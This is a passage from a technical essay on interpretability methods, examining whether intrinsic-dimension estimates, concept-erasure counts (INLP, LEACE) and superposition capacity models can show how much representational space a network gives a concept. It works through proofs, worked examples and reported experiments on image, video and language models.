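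The proof uses a precise definition of dimension, which is also the quantity that TwoNN, Levina and Bickel's estimator and Gride all target. Let $m(x, r)$ be the share of the data that lies within distance $r$ of a point $x$. On a $d$-dimensional set this share shrinks like $r^d$, so the dimension at $x$ is

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log m(x, r)}{\log r}.$$

A Lipschitz layer with constant $L$ sends everything within $r$ of $x$ to within $Lr$ of the image of $x$, so the new ball of radius $Lr$ holds at least as much of the data as the old ball of radius $r$. As the radius shrinks, the share of data around the image therefore can't fall at a faster rate than the share around $x$. The constant $L$ doesn't affect the limit, because it adds only a fixed amount to $\log r$, whose magnitude grows without bound. The new dimension is therefore at most the old one, even if the layer stretches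 or folds the data.

True dimension therefore stays level or falls from layer to layer, while the estimates rise. If the estimator followed a fixed rule by which a larger true dimension gives a larger estimate, such as always returning half the true dimension, its estimates would never rise either. The bias must therefore change from layer to layer, which undermines the defence that the estimates are lower bounds whose relative sizes are still informative.

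The estimates still rose within every class when Schulte and Rügamer tested one class of images at a time. Images of different classes may lie on separate surfaces, and pooling them could distort the estimates, but the theorem applies to each surface separately. Schulte and Rügamer ran TwoNN on the layers of ResNet-34, a trained image classifier, using 500 images from each of the seven largest categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Three other classifiers gave similar results.

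The theorem needs more care for language models because their attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, are Lipschitz only when the inputs are bounded. Schulte and Rügamer also argue more directly that because a language model has a finite vocabulary, all possible prompts of finite length can produce only a countable set of activations. A countable set has dimension zero by this definition, so the true dimension is zero at every layer. Yet when they ran Gride on 10,000 prompts in three language models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each, the estimates were well above zero and rose in the early layers.

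They then investigated why the estimates rise. In the language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers, which pushed their ratios towards 1. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 12 and a layer adds 10 to both, the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1. If every point behaved like this, the TwoNN estimate would rise from 5.5 to 10.5.

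The number of units per layer couldn't explain the growth, because it was constant at 4,096 in the language models. The average angle between activations hardly changed either. The lengths of the activations grew in step with the neighbour distances, and Schulte and Rügamer consider this expansion a likely driver. But expansion alone can't explain the growth, because doubling every distance leaves every ratio the same, so some directions must have grown more than others.

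The closest match was with an entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of the activations' variance along the $i$th principal direction, the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy of the variance distribution across directions is zero when one direction has all the variance and $\ln 10$ when ten directions share it equally. Across layers, this entropy rose and fell almost exactly as the dimension estimates did, in both image and language models. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates reflect how evenly variance is spread over flat directions, which makes them closer to an effective rank than to an intrinsic dimension. Their evidence is that the curves are similar, which does not prove that the spread of variance causes the pattern.

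A separate calculation supports the connection. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, mathematically derived the dimension TwoNN gives for a Gaussian cloud with a different variance along each axis, and found that it depends on those variances. The dependence probably arises because the data are sparse. When Levina and Bickel stretched a five-dimensional cloud, their estimate hardly changed until the cloud was almost a line. A thousand points have close neighbours in five dimensions but not in hundreds.

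### What an estimate at a finite scale can describe

The best reply to Schulte and Rügamer is that a useful estimate of dimension doesn't require the limit. Facco and colleagues give the example of a molecule with $N$ atoms, whose possible shapes have about $3N$ dimensions if we count every tiny vibration. But because the atoms block one another, the molecule can move appreciably in far fewer ways. They call the full count irrelevant for practical purposes and designed their method to find the smaller one. A language model's dimension of zero is likewise irrelevant because it depends on distances far smaller than any between real activations.

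A Lipschitz layer can raise the dimension measured at a finite scale. For example, if 300 points lie on a strip one unit long and a ten-thousandth of a unit wide, the gaps between neighbours are much larger than the width, so TwoNN gives about 1. If a layer stretches the width to one unit, the points fill a square and TwoNN gives about 2. The true dimension is 2 throughout, as the theorem requires, but the higher estimate reflects a real change, because a direction that was negligible has become as large as the other. The early rise in real networks could have the same cause. This is compatible with Schulte and Rügamer's explanation, since stretching the narrow direction also spreads the variance more evenly.

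Osman and colleagues provide evidence that finite-scale estimates follow a regular pattern. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B passages that ended in a noun and recorded the activation at that noun. Every dataset had 10,000 passages, but the number of different nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000. They ran Gride with neighbourhoods of $k = 16$ to $k = 512$ points, comparing the distance to the $k$th neighbour with the distance to the $k/2$th.

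Their explanation assumes that activations for the same noun cluster together. With 25 nouns, each noun has 400 passages, so a point's 128 nearest neighbours can all involve its own noun. The estimate then describes how one noun varies with its context, which they call the local regime. With 1,000 nouns, each noun has 10 passages, so most of the 128 neighbours involve other nouns. The estimate then describes how different nouns are arranged, which they call the global regime. The change should begin when the number of nouns reaches $N/k$, which is about 78 for 10,000 passages and $k = 128$.

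The data fitted this prediction at all six scales with no free parameters. Datasets with fewer nouns gave higher estimates in the local regime and lower estimates in the global regime. The clustering weakened in later layers. For the most varied datasets, only 20% to 40% of a point's neighbours in the final layers shared its noun, still far more than chance.

In the same experiments, nouns in ordinary text had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. This doesn't show that nouns have a richer representation, because the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

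If the estimates really track the spread of variance, a researcher could measure that spread directly with the participation ratio. This measure has its own bias when examples are few, but the bias is easier to correct. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that with $P$ inputs and $Q$ units sampled from a larger population, the ordinary estimate is roughly

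$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true value}}.$$

In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit in a layer, so only the number of inputs matters. Suppose two concepts both have a true participation ratio of 100, and an auditor has 300 examples of one and 50 of the other. The ordinary estimates would be about 75 and 33, so the first concept would appear to have more than twice as many dimensions as the second.

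The usual calculation is biased because it multiplies some inputs' activations by themselves, as if they were separate samples. Chun and colleagues average only over combinations of distinct inputs, which removes most of the bias. They tested the correction on the language model Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. As they reduced the number of sentences, the corrected value stayed nearly constant while the uncorrected value fell. Even with only a tenth of the sentences, the corrected participation ratio rose towards the middle layers and then declined. The mid-layer peak therefore also appears in a linear measure, which the theorem about Lipschitz layers does not constrain.

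### One concept and a few hundred examples

Suppose an auditor has 300 biographies labelled by gender and profession and wants to estimate the intrinsic dimension of each concept in one layer. Bias would be a bigger problem than random sampling error. If TwoNN's assumptions held and the true dimension were 10, the estimate would usually fall within about 1.1 of it. That margin covers only sampling error, but 300 points are far too few to fill a ten-dimensional set, so the bias could be much larger.

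The auditor also has little room to vary the scale. A point's 64 nearest neighbours would already make up a fifth of the data, so they could test only a few neighbourhood sizes before wide neighbourhoods biased the estimate. Keeping a tenth of the points to reduce the effect of noise would leave 30.

The distances also depend on everything in the biographies, including their length, style and subject, so an estimate from all 300 activations would describe all of that variation together. Restricting the sample to one profession would be worse, because profession would then be constant and the estimate would describe only the other variation. Similarly, the per-class test on ImageNet is good evidence about the estimator, but it measures how images within a class differ, not the dimension of the concept that separates the classes.

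Comparing gender with profession would run into the problem that Osman and colleagues found with nouns and prepositions. Divided evenly, the 300 biographies would provide 150 for each of the two genders but only about 11 for each of the 28 professions. If the activations clustered by label, a neighbourhood of 32 points could stay within one gender but would have to include several professions. The auditor would then be comparing variation within a gender to the arrangement of different professions.

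Averaging the activations for each label would remove much of the unrelated variation, as it did for the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it would leave only 2 points for gender and 28 for profession. The method is better suited to concepts with many ordered values, such as counts or dates, if there are enough examples of each value.

Several hundred points can be enough for an accurate estimate when the set has only two or three dimensions and little noise. Even then, the estimate would mostly reflect how many latent variables the concept has and would reveal little about the concept's value to the training objective.

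## Counting the directions that must be erased

Distances between activations reflect everything that varies across the inputs, so they are a poor way to isolate one concept. Another method uses the concept's labels. A researcher deletes directions from the activations until a probe can no longer recover the label, and takes the number of deleted directions as the concept's dimension. Joseph and colleagues used this method to count about 20 directions for physical plausibility and 40 to 50 for motion.

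### Deleting one probe after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the usual procedure, iterative null-space projection (INLP). They wanted to remove gender and other protected attributes from representations of text. For a yes/no concept, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the activations. Scale its weights to length 1 and call the result $w$.
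2. Delete that direction by replacing every activation $h$ with $h - (w^\top h)\,w$. The probe now gives the same output for every input.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and delete its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

Each probe's direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so $n$ rounds remove at most $n$ dimensions. If the concept has $k$ labels, a probe has one weight vector per label, so a single round can remove up to $k$ dimensions.

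Ravfogel and colleagues tested the procedure on GloVe, a large table of word vectors, using thousands of words with a male or female association. At first, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Deleting ten directions chosen by hand, such as "he" minus "she", left it at 80.7%. They concluded that gender is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

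However, the researchers set the number of rounds themselves. They used 35 rounds for the word vectors and 300 probes for biographies encoded by BERT, but fewer might have been enough. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. After the 35 rounds, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy.

### Deleting the concept in one step

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the gender experiments, but deleted the direction from one group's average vector to the other's. One deletion stopped linear probes from recovering gender, whereas INLP needed 10 to 15.

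Haghighatkhah and colleagues trace the difference to the type of probe. INLP's probe was a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two groups. Only the points at the edge of each group determine where that gap lies, so deleting the probe's direction can leave most of the two groups well separated. INLP had also seemed to improve the word vectors, since their agreement with human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random deletions after their single targeted one, so INLP's later rounds seem to act much like random deletions.

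Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess, measured by expected loss, if and only if every label has the same mean activation. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. A linear probe's average output over the examples with a given label equals its output at their mean activation. For the usual convex loss functions, the average loss over those examples is never lower than the loss at that average output. If every label has the same mean, that output is the same for all labels, so the probe's expected loss is at least as high as that of always giving that output.

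The limits of one direction for a yes/no concept and $k-1$ for $k$ labels therefore hold for linear probes trained with other convex losses as well as least squares. The guarantee is about expected loss, though, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank one group above the other more often than chance when their means are equal.

An example adapted from Belrose and colleagues shows how their method selects an edit. Let a signal $S$ and an unrelated quantity $N$ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The network stores two features, $S+N$ and $N$, and the label is "yes" when $S$ is +1. The "yes" activations are (2, 1) and (0, −1), with mean (1, 0). The "no" activations are (0, 1) and (−2, −1), with mean (−1, 0). Setting the first feature to zero makes the means equal, with an average squared change of 2. Replacing the first feature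 with a copy of the second, so that every activation becomes $(N, N)$, also makes the means equal, with an average squared change of 1. Both edits have rank 1 and remove all the information about $S$, but the method uses the second because it changes the activations less.

LEACE finds this smaller edit in three steps. It first whitens the activations, which means transforming them so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. It then deletes the directions that correlate with the label and reverses the whitening. The formula is

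$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h]),$$

where $W$ whitens, $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening.

One-shot methods give far lower counts than INLP on the same concepts:

| Concept and representation | Source | INLP | One-shot deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, GloVe | Haghighatkhah and colleagues | 10–15 | 1 |
| Coarse parts of speech, BERT | Belrose and colleagues | 360 | 17 |
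| Coarse parts of speech, BERT | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 240 | 12 |
| Fine parts of speech, BERT | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 765 | 45 |
| Grammatical dependencies, BERT | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 779 | 41 |

The INLP figures depend heavily on the procedure. The 360 is 20 rounds times 18 labels, and a probe still did better than guessing afterward. The 779 is larger than the 768 units in a layer of the standard BERT model, so those deletions can't all have removed independent directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that BERT predicted 8.7% of words correctly after those deletions, compared with 4.7% after an equal number of random ones. The damage from INLP therefore reveals little about how much the model relies on grammatical dependencies.

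Belrose and colleagues also deleted part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model, removing no more directions per layer than there are part-of-speech labels. This raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A concept can therefore matter a lot to the training objective even if erasing it takes only a few directions per layer.

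### Tens of directions for motion

Joseph and colleagues probed two families of video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. For motion, they generated 392 short videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions, at one of seven speeds, from one of seven starting positions. For physical plausibility, they used IntPhys, a set of matched videos in which an object may, for example, vanish or turn from a cube into a cone. They averaged each layer's activations over the video and ran a version of INLP. The probe for motion direction predicted two numbers, the sine and cosine of the angle, so each round deleted two directions from the activation space.

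The paper states its stopping rules twice, and they differ:

| Property | Rule in the figure caption | Rule in the description of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Motion direction | $R^2$ below 0.3 | $R^2$ below 0.1, or average error above 80° |
| Speed | $R^2$ below 0.1 | $R^2$ below 0.05, or error above 90% of a random baseline |
| Physical plausibility | Accuracy below 55% | Accuracy or AUC (a measure of ranking) below 55% |

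The caption's rules for direction and speed would stop the procedure sooner and give lower counts. The reported dimensions also vary. In the main text, motion direction takes up 40 to 50 dimensions, rising to as many as 80 near the output. An appendix table for the Large version of V-JEPA 2 gives 136 at layer 8, 66 at layer 10 and 400 in each of the last four layers. In a separate experiment, when the researchers trained on 240 videos, the procedure stopped at layer 8 after 25 probes, or 50 dimensions, compared with the table's 136 for the same layer. Some of the spread may come from counting probes in one place and directions in another.

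Joseph and colleagues then tested whether these directions control a probe's output. They edited activations so that the probes from the procedure would all output 90° as the direction of motion, and checked the result with a new probe trained on different videos. Before the edit, the new probe's average error from the 90° target was 82.9°. Editing along the directions of one to five probes left an error of more than 50°, while using 20 probes reduced it to 11.9°. They conclude that the models' representation of motion is distributed and specific to each task, rather than stored in a few compact variables as it would be in a physics engine.

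The steering test is separate evidence that a change along many probe directions shifts the decoded motion. However, the test measured a probe's output, not the model's predictions about the video. Probes trained on small samples can also weight the same features quite differently, so a push along one probe's direction might barely change another's output, even if the signal were simple.

The number of directions deleted is harder to defend as a measure of dimension. Belrose and colleagues extend their result to numerical labels for probes that minimize squared error. The sine and cosine are two numbers, so deleting two directions is enough to hide them from such probes. By the same reasoning, one direction is enough to hide physical plausibility. The counts of 40 to 50 and about 20 must therefore measure something other than the smallest deletion that would work.

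Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, used repeated deletion on a smaller model, VideoMAE-base, and found only two or three directions for physical plausibility, a yes/no label. The closest comparison is the count of about 20 for plausibility, though Alam presents the result as a complement to the 40 to 80 dimensions for motion direction. Even the two plausibility counts come from different protocols, since Alam trained on 216 videos and compressed the activations to 64 components before fitting each probe. The first probe was right 70% of the time, compared with roughly 85% to 95% in V-JEPA 2, so its accuracy had less far to drop before reaching chance.

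Alam could also steer the plausibility reading with a single vector, whereas steering motion took 20 probes. This difference doesn't show that plausibility has a simpler representation, because the vector came from the weights of the same probe that measured the result, and adding enough of it was bound to change that probe's output.

### One signal, counted as one direction or two

Jin and colleagues proved that the count can change when the concept does not. Their example has a signal $S$ and independent noise $N$, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is "yes" when $S$ is positive, and the network stores the features

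$$(S + aN,\; N).$$

The number $a$ sets how much noise is mixed into the first feature. The mixing loses no information for any $a$, because subtracting $a$ times the second feature from the first recovers $S$ exactly. Setting the first feature to zero always hides the label completely, so both the sufficient dimension and the guarding rank are 1. The erasure count is 1 when $a = 0$ and 2 otherwise.

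When $a = 0$, the features are $S$ and $N$. The best probe uses only $S$, and deleting it leaves only noise, so the count is 1.

When $a = 1$, the features are $S+N$ and $N$, as in the example with four activations, which is enough to work through the procedure by hand. The best least-squares probe subtracts the second feature from the first, because $(S+N) - N = S$. Its weights are therefore proportional to (1, −1). Deleting that direction moves each activation to the nearest point at which the two features are equal:

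| $S$ (the label) | $N$ | Activation | After one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The "yes" activations now average (0.5, 0.5) and the "no" activations average (−0.5, −0.5). A second probe can still do better than guessing, so the procedure continues. Deleting the second probe's direction removes everything that is left, including the noise feature, and the count is 2.

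The extra round is needed because a probe's weights do two jobs. They pick up the signal and they cancel noise that would obscure it. For a least-squares probe,

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean activations for the two answers. The direction that needs deleting is $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, which is (1, 0) up to scale in the example. The probe's direction is (1, −1) because of the correlation between the features. INLP can therefore overcount even with unlimited data and a probe that takes every point into account.

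The jump from 1 to 2 is abrupt, but the amount of signal left after the first deletion grows smoothly with $a$. A second probe that predicts $S$ itself would reach

$$R^2 = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1+a^2)^2}.$$

This is 0.2 at $a = 1$ but only about 0.01 at $a = 0.1$. A remainder that small would fall below a practical stopping threshold, so the count would be 1. Jin and colleagues give a similar formula for the yes/no label and say that the exact jump need not have a large practical effect.

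### Finite data and larger spaces

Jin and colleagues tested how much the effect matters in practice by running Joseph and colleagues' procedure on artificial activations, for which the right answer was known, instead of video activations. They used the probe settings and stopping rule that Joseph and colleagues described. The signal was the sine and cosine of a random angle, the noise was another pair of numbers, and the features again mixed the noise into the signal. Deleting two directions was always enough to hide the angle, and one round deletes two.

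With 4,000 examples, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs, both with no mixing and at $a = 0.25$. At $a = 0.25$, the formula for the remainder gives an $R^2$ of about 0.05, below the threshold of 0.1. At $a = 0.5$ and above, every run took at least two rounds. At $a = 1$, the average $R^2$ after the first deletion was 0.195, close to the predicted 0.2.

At $a = 1$, however, the procedure took an average of 5.75 rounds instead of two, and two of the 20 runs had not finished when they reached the limit of eight. Joseph and colleagues doubled the number of rounds to get a dimension, but doing that here gives about 11.5 dimensions in a space that has only four. Successive deletions had overlapped, so the number of rounds was no longer a count of independent directions.

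Sample size also affected the number of rounds. With 500 examples and no mixing, the procedure took at least two rounds in 45% of runs, although one was enough in principle. In another test, Jin and colleagues generated activations with 1,024 features, only one of which carried a yes/no label. They estimated the difference between the "yes" and "no" means from a sample and deleted that direction. A new probe then scored an AUROC of 0.881 with a sample of 100 examples and 0.572 with 8,000. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" above a random "no", so 0.5 is guessing. V-JEPA 2 Large also has 1,024 units per layer, and the motion dataset had 392 videos. Poorly estimated directions could therefore have added rounds to the count for motion, though this test doesn't show how many.

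A larger control used exact calculations instead of samples. The activations had eight features and the target had two components, so deleting two directions was enough. Deleting one direction at a time gave a count of 2 in the original coordinates. Jin and colleagues then mixed the features with 50 random invertible maps at each of four strengths. Even at the mildest strength, which stretched some directions three times as much as others, the procedure deleted all eight directions for every map.

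The course of the deletions also depends on the coordinates in a real model. Jin and colleagues took V-JEPA 2 features for 1,600 photographs, labelled by whether a hand was touching something, and rescaled them by factors that differed by up to ten times between directions. Before any deletion, probes did equally well on the original and rescaled features, with an AUROC of 0.822. After ten deletions, newly trained probes averaged 0.665 on the original features and 0.776 on the rescaled ones, and they scored higher on the rescaled features in all 25 comparisons. The experiment doesn't give a dimension for hand contact.

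### Which coordinates should count?

A network's function often leaves its coordinates open. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, gives the basic argument. If the next layer computes $Wh$, an engineer can replace $h$ with $Dh$ for any invertible matrix $D$ and replace $W$ with $WD^{-1}$. The result is

$$(WD^{-1})(Dh) = Wh,$$

so the network's output is unchanged. The lengths of activations and the angles between them can change, however, and INLP uses those angles whenever it deletes a direction.

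This is a serious problem for inferring value from size. Suppose a linear layer follows the features $(S+aN, N)$. It can undo the mixing at any $a$, so the network can compute the same function with the same loss. Losing access to $S$ would then raise the loss by the same amount at every $a$, and the concept would be equally valuable to the objective. But the erasure count would still be 1 at $a = 0$ and 2 at every other $a$.

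One defense of erasure counts is that real networks don't allow every such change. Many layers first divide an activation by a measure of its length, and mixing features as in the example would change that length. Rotations preserve length, and Jin and colleagues found that 20 random rotations of the V-JEPA 2 features didn't change the results of the deletions. The count can therefore soundly describe one network in its own coordinates. But two concepts of equal value could still have different counts in that network, just because one is more entangled with correlated noise.

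Jin and colleagues also offer a constructive answer. INLP relies on a metric, a rule that defines lengths and angles. If a researcher fixes the metric before starting and converts it along with the activations whenever the coordinates change, every step of the deletion corresponds exactly and the count stays the same. Under a change of coordinates that turns a row of activations $x$ into $xA$, the metric $G$ for the probe's weights becomes

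$$G' = A^\top G A.$$

The researcher must convert any penalty on the probe's weights in the same way.

The covariance matrix of the activations is one possible metric, and it converts by this rule automatically. In the worked example, deletion under this metric turns $(S+N, N)$ into $(N, N)$, which is the edit LEACE makes. No signal remains, so the count is 1. In the eight-dimensional control, the covariance metric gave a count of 2 every time.

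A count that is the same in every coordinate system isn't necessarily the right one. Starting with ordinary distances in the coordinates $(S, N)$ and converting them properly gives a count of 1 in every coordinate system, while starting with $(S+N, N)$ gives 2. The proof applies equally to both, and Jin and colleagues say that it gives no metric, including the covariance, a privileged status.

The covariance has the advantage of coming from the activations themselves, but it depends on which inputs the researcher chose, and common methods of estimating it from small samples break the exact conversion rule. A more basic drawback for an audit is that, with a least-squares probe and the exact covariance, the count for a yes/no concept never exceeds 1, however much the objective values the concept. This is because the count equals the concept's guarding rank against such probes, which is at most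 1.

### Other measures under the same test

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) applied a similar test to parallel analysis, a common way to decide how many principal components to keep. Parallel analysis shuffles each feature's values independently across the examples, which destroys the correlations between features. It then keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data would produce.

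Karasan rotated the activations of five language models in ways that left their outputs unchanged. A rotation preserves the variance along the principal components but changes the variance of each individual feature, which alters the shuffled data used for comparison. In a version of the test that isolated this effect, the number of components changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases. The full procedure used the components to judge whether a retrieved text contained the evidence for an answer, and rotation changed its verdict at a median rate of 26%. Repeating the shuffling with a different random seed changed none of the 1,200 matched verdicts. Scores that depend only on rotation-invariant quantities stayed stable and separated texts with the evidence from texts without it about as well as the full procedure.

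The same distinction applies to other measures of dimension. A rotation preserves all distances, while a stretch or a mixing of features preserves only the information and the linear relations:

| Measure | After a rotation | After any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| True intrinsic dimension | Same | Same |
| TwoNN estimate from a finite sample | Same | Can change |
| Exact linear span | Same | Same |
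| Participation ratio | Same | Can change |
| Components kept by parallel analysis | Can change | Can change |
| Erasure count with ordinary distances | Same | Can change |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Same | Same |
| Guarding rank against all linear probes | Same | Same |

The exact linear span passes both tests, but noise inflates it. A concept's value can do little to raise the other measures that pass, so switching to them would solve the problem of coordinates without helping an auditor infer value.

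## How a loss function shares out limited dimensions

The third premise is that training gives more dimensions to concepts that are more valuable to the objective. Its best support comes from toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data. Researchers choose the features in that data and know how important each one is. A feature here is a property with a single number for each input, such as the brightness of an image, so a concept may consist of one feature or several. In some cases, researchers can also calculate how the network with the lowest possible loss would divide its dimensions among the features.

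### Superposition

A layer with $m$ units has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more than $m$ features if some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with two features and one dimension. Each feature equals 1 for a fraction $p$ of inputs and 0 for the rest, independently of the other. The network stores the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Applying ReLU to $h$ recovers the first feature, and applying it to $-h$ recovers the second, except when both features are present, because $h$ is then 0, just as it is when neither is present.

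If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, both are present in 0.25% of them, and sharing the dimension gives a total expected squared error of 0.005. If the network stored only the first feature and always output 0 for the second, the error would be 0.05. Sharing gives the lower error whenever $p$, the probability that each feature is present, is below one half.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features of different importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the two most important each got a dimension and the network dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored the four most important as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Importance determined which features the network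 stored, but how many it stored depended on how rare they were.

In these networks, representing a feature lowers the loss, but overlap between features raises it, because the presence of one feature looks like a weak version of another. In a purely linear network, overlap raises the loss so much that storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total. ReLU reduces this harm by removing negative interference when only one feature is present.

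### Capacity as a fraction of a dimension

To measure sharing, let $w_i$ be the vector by which the activation moves when feature $i$ increases by one unit, and write $g_{ij}$ for the dot product of $w_i$ and $w_j$. Scherlis and colleagues define the feature's capacity as

$$C_i = \frac{g_{ii}^2}{\sum_j g_{ij}^2},$$

where the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. If $w_i$ is perpendicular to every other feature's vector, all the other terms are zero and the capacity is 1. Two unit vectors that point in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or one half, each. For three unit vectors spread evenly around a plane, every dot product between different vectors is −½, so each capacity is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds.

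The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions, so each can be read as a fraction of a dimension. The three evenly spread vectors have a capacity of two thirds each, which adds up to the two dimensions of their plane. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity of feature $i$ is also the fraction of its variance explained by projecting the activation onto $w_i$.

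### The allocation rule

Scherlis and colleagues treat the division of dimensions as a budget problem. Suppose that the loss depends on the capacities of the features, that extra capacity never raises it, and that the network can achieve any division that respects the limits. With $D$ dimensions, the best network minimizes

$$L(C_1, \dots, C_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i C_i \le D, \qquad 0 \le C_i \le 1.$$

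Imagine taking a little capacity away from one feature and giving it to another. If the loss falls overall, the original division wasn't the best one. At the best division no such transfer helps, so every feature that has a fraction of a dimension must have the same marginal benefit, meaning the reduction in loss from a little more capacity. Call this common threshold $\theta$. Then

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} \;\begin{cases} \le \theta & \text{if } C_i = 0,\\ = \theta & \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1,\\ \ge \theta & \text{if } C_i = 1. \end{cases}$$

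A feature's capacity stays at 0 if even the first small amount would bring less benefit than the threshold. It stays at 1, a full dimension, if the marginal benefit at that point is still above the threshold.

The rule concerns marginal benefit, whereas a concept's value is the total rise in loss if the network could not use it. Two features that share dimensions have equal marginal benefits even if one is worth far more in total. Their capacities differ because one takes more capacity before its marginal benefit falls to $\theta$. The link between capacity and value therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each extra unit of capacity is worth more than the last, the best division gives each feature a full dimension or none, so no features share.

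### A model with an exact solution

Scherlis and colleagues worked out the rule fully for a network whose task is to compute

$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2.$$

The features $x_i$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network forms $D$ weighted sums of the features, squares each sum, and adds the squares and a constant. With fewer sums than features, it can't compute $y$ exactly. Its loss is the squared error.

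The solution also depends on the kurtosis, $k = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$, which is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If a feature is uniformly distributed between $-a$ and $a$ in a fraction $p$ of inputs and zero in the rest, its kurtosis is $1.8/p$. The kurtosis is therefore 9 for a feature present in 20% of inputs and 5 for one present in 36%.

Write $n_i$ for the squared length of $w_i$. The expected loss is

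$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i \left[ (k-1)(n_i - v_i)^2 + 2 n_i^2\left(\frac{1}{C_i} - 1\right) \right].$$

The first part of the loss comes from giving a feature the wrong strength. The second comes from interference, and is zero for a feature with a dimension to itself. Higher kurtosis gives more weight to the first part, so rare features, which have high kurtosis, can overlap more.

Each feature's contribution involves only its own length and capacity, which makes the problem solvable. For a given capacity, the best squared length is

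$$n_i = \frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3) + 2/C_i}.$$

The marginal benefit of capacity is $2(n_i/C_i)^2$. It has to be the same for all features that share dimensions, so their squared lengths must be proportional to their capacities: $n_i = \lambda C_i$, with the same $\lambda$ for each. Putting this into the formula for the best length gives

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

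with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. The value of $\lambda$ follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to $D$.

A feature gets a full dimension if its importance $v_i$ is at least $\lambda$, and nothing if $v_i$ is at most $2\lambda/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the kurtosis. Between these thresholds, capacity rises linearly with importance. At a kurtosis of 9, features share dimensions if their importance is between $\lambda/4$ and $\lambda$. At a kurtosis of 5, the range starts at $\lambda/2$, and at 3 it vanishes. Below 3, the $D$ most important features get one dimension each.

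In this model, a feature's importance, $v_i$, differs from its value to the objective, which is how much the loss would rise if the network could not use the feature. Without feature $i$, the network would do best to replace $v_i x_i^2$ with its average, and the loss would rise by the variance of that term, $v_i^2(k-1)$. When all features have the same kurtosis $k$, importance and value rank them in the same order, but doubling a feature's importance quadruples its value.

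### Three features in two dimensions

Take three features with importances 1.2, 1 and 0.8, two dimensions, and a kurtosis of 9. The rule becomes

$$C_i = \frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{3}.$$

The importances add up to 3, so the capacities add up to $4/\lambda - 1$. Setting this equal to 2 gives $\lambda = 4/3$, and each capacity is then the feature's importance minus one third:

| Kurtosis | Importances | Capacities | Squared lengths |
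|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.2, 1, 0.8 | 0.87, 0.67, 0.47 | 1.16, 0.89, 0.62 |
| 5 | 1.2, 1, 0.8 | 1, 0.67, 0.33 | 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 |
| Below 3 | 1.2, 1, 0.8 | 1, 1, 0 | 1.2, 1, 0 |
| 9 | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 0.8, 0.8 |
| 9 | 30, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 30, 0.8, 0.8 |

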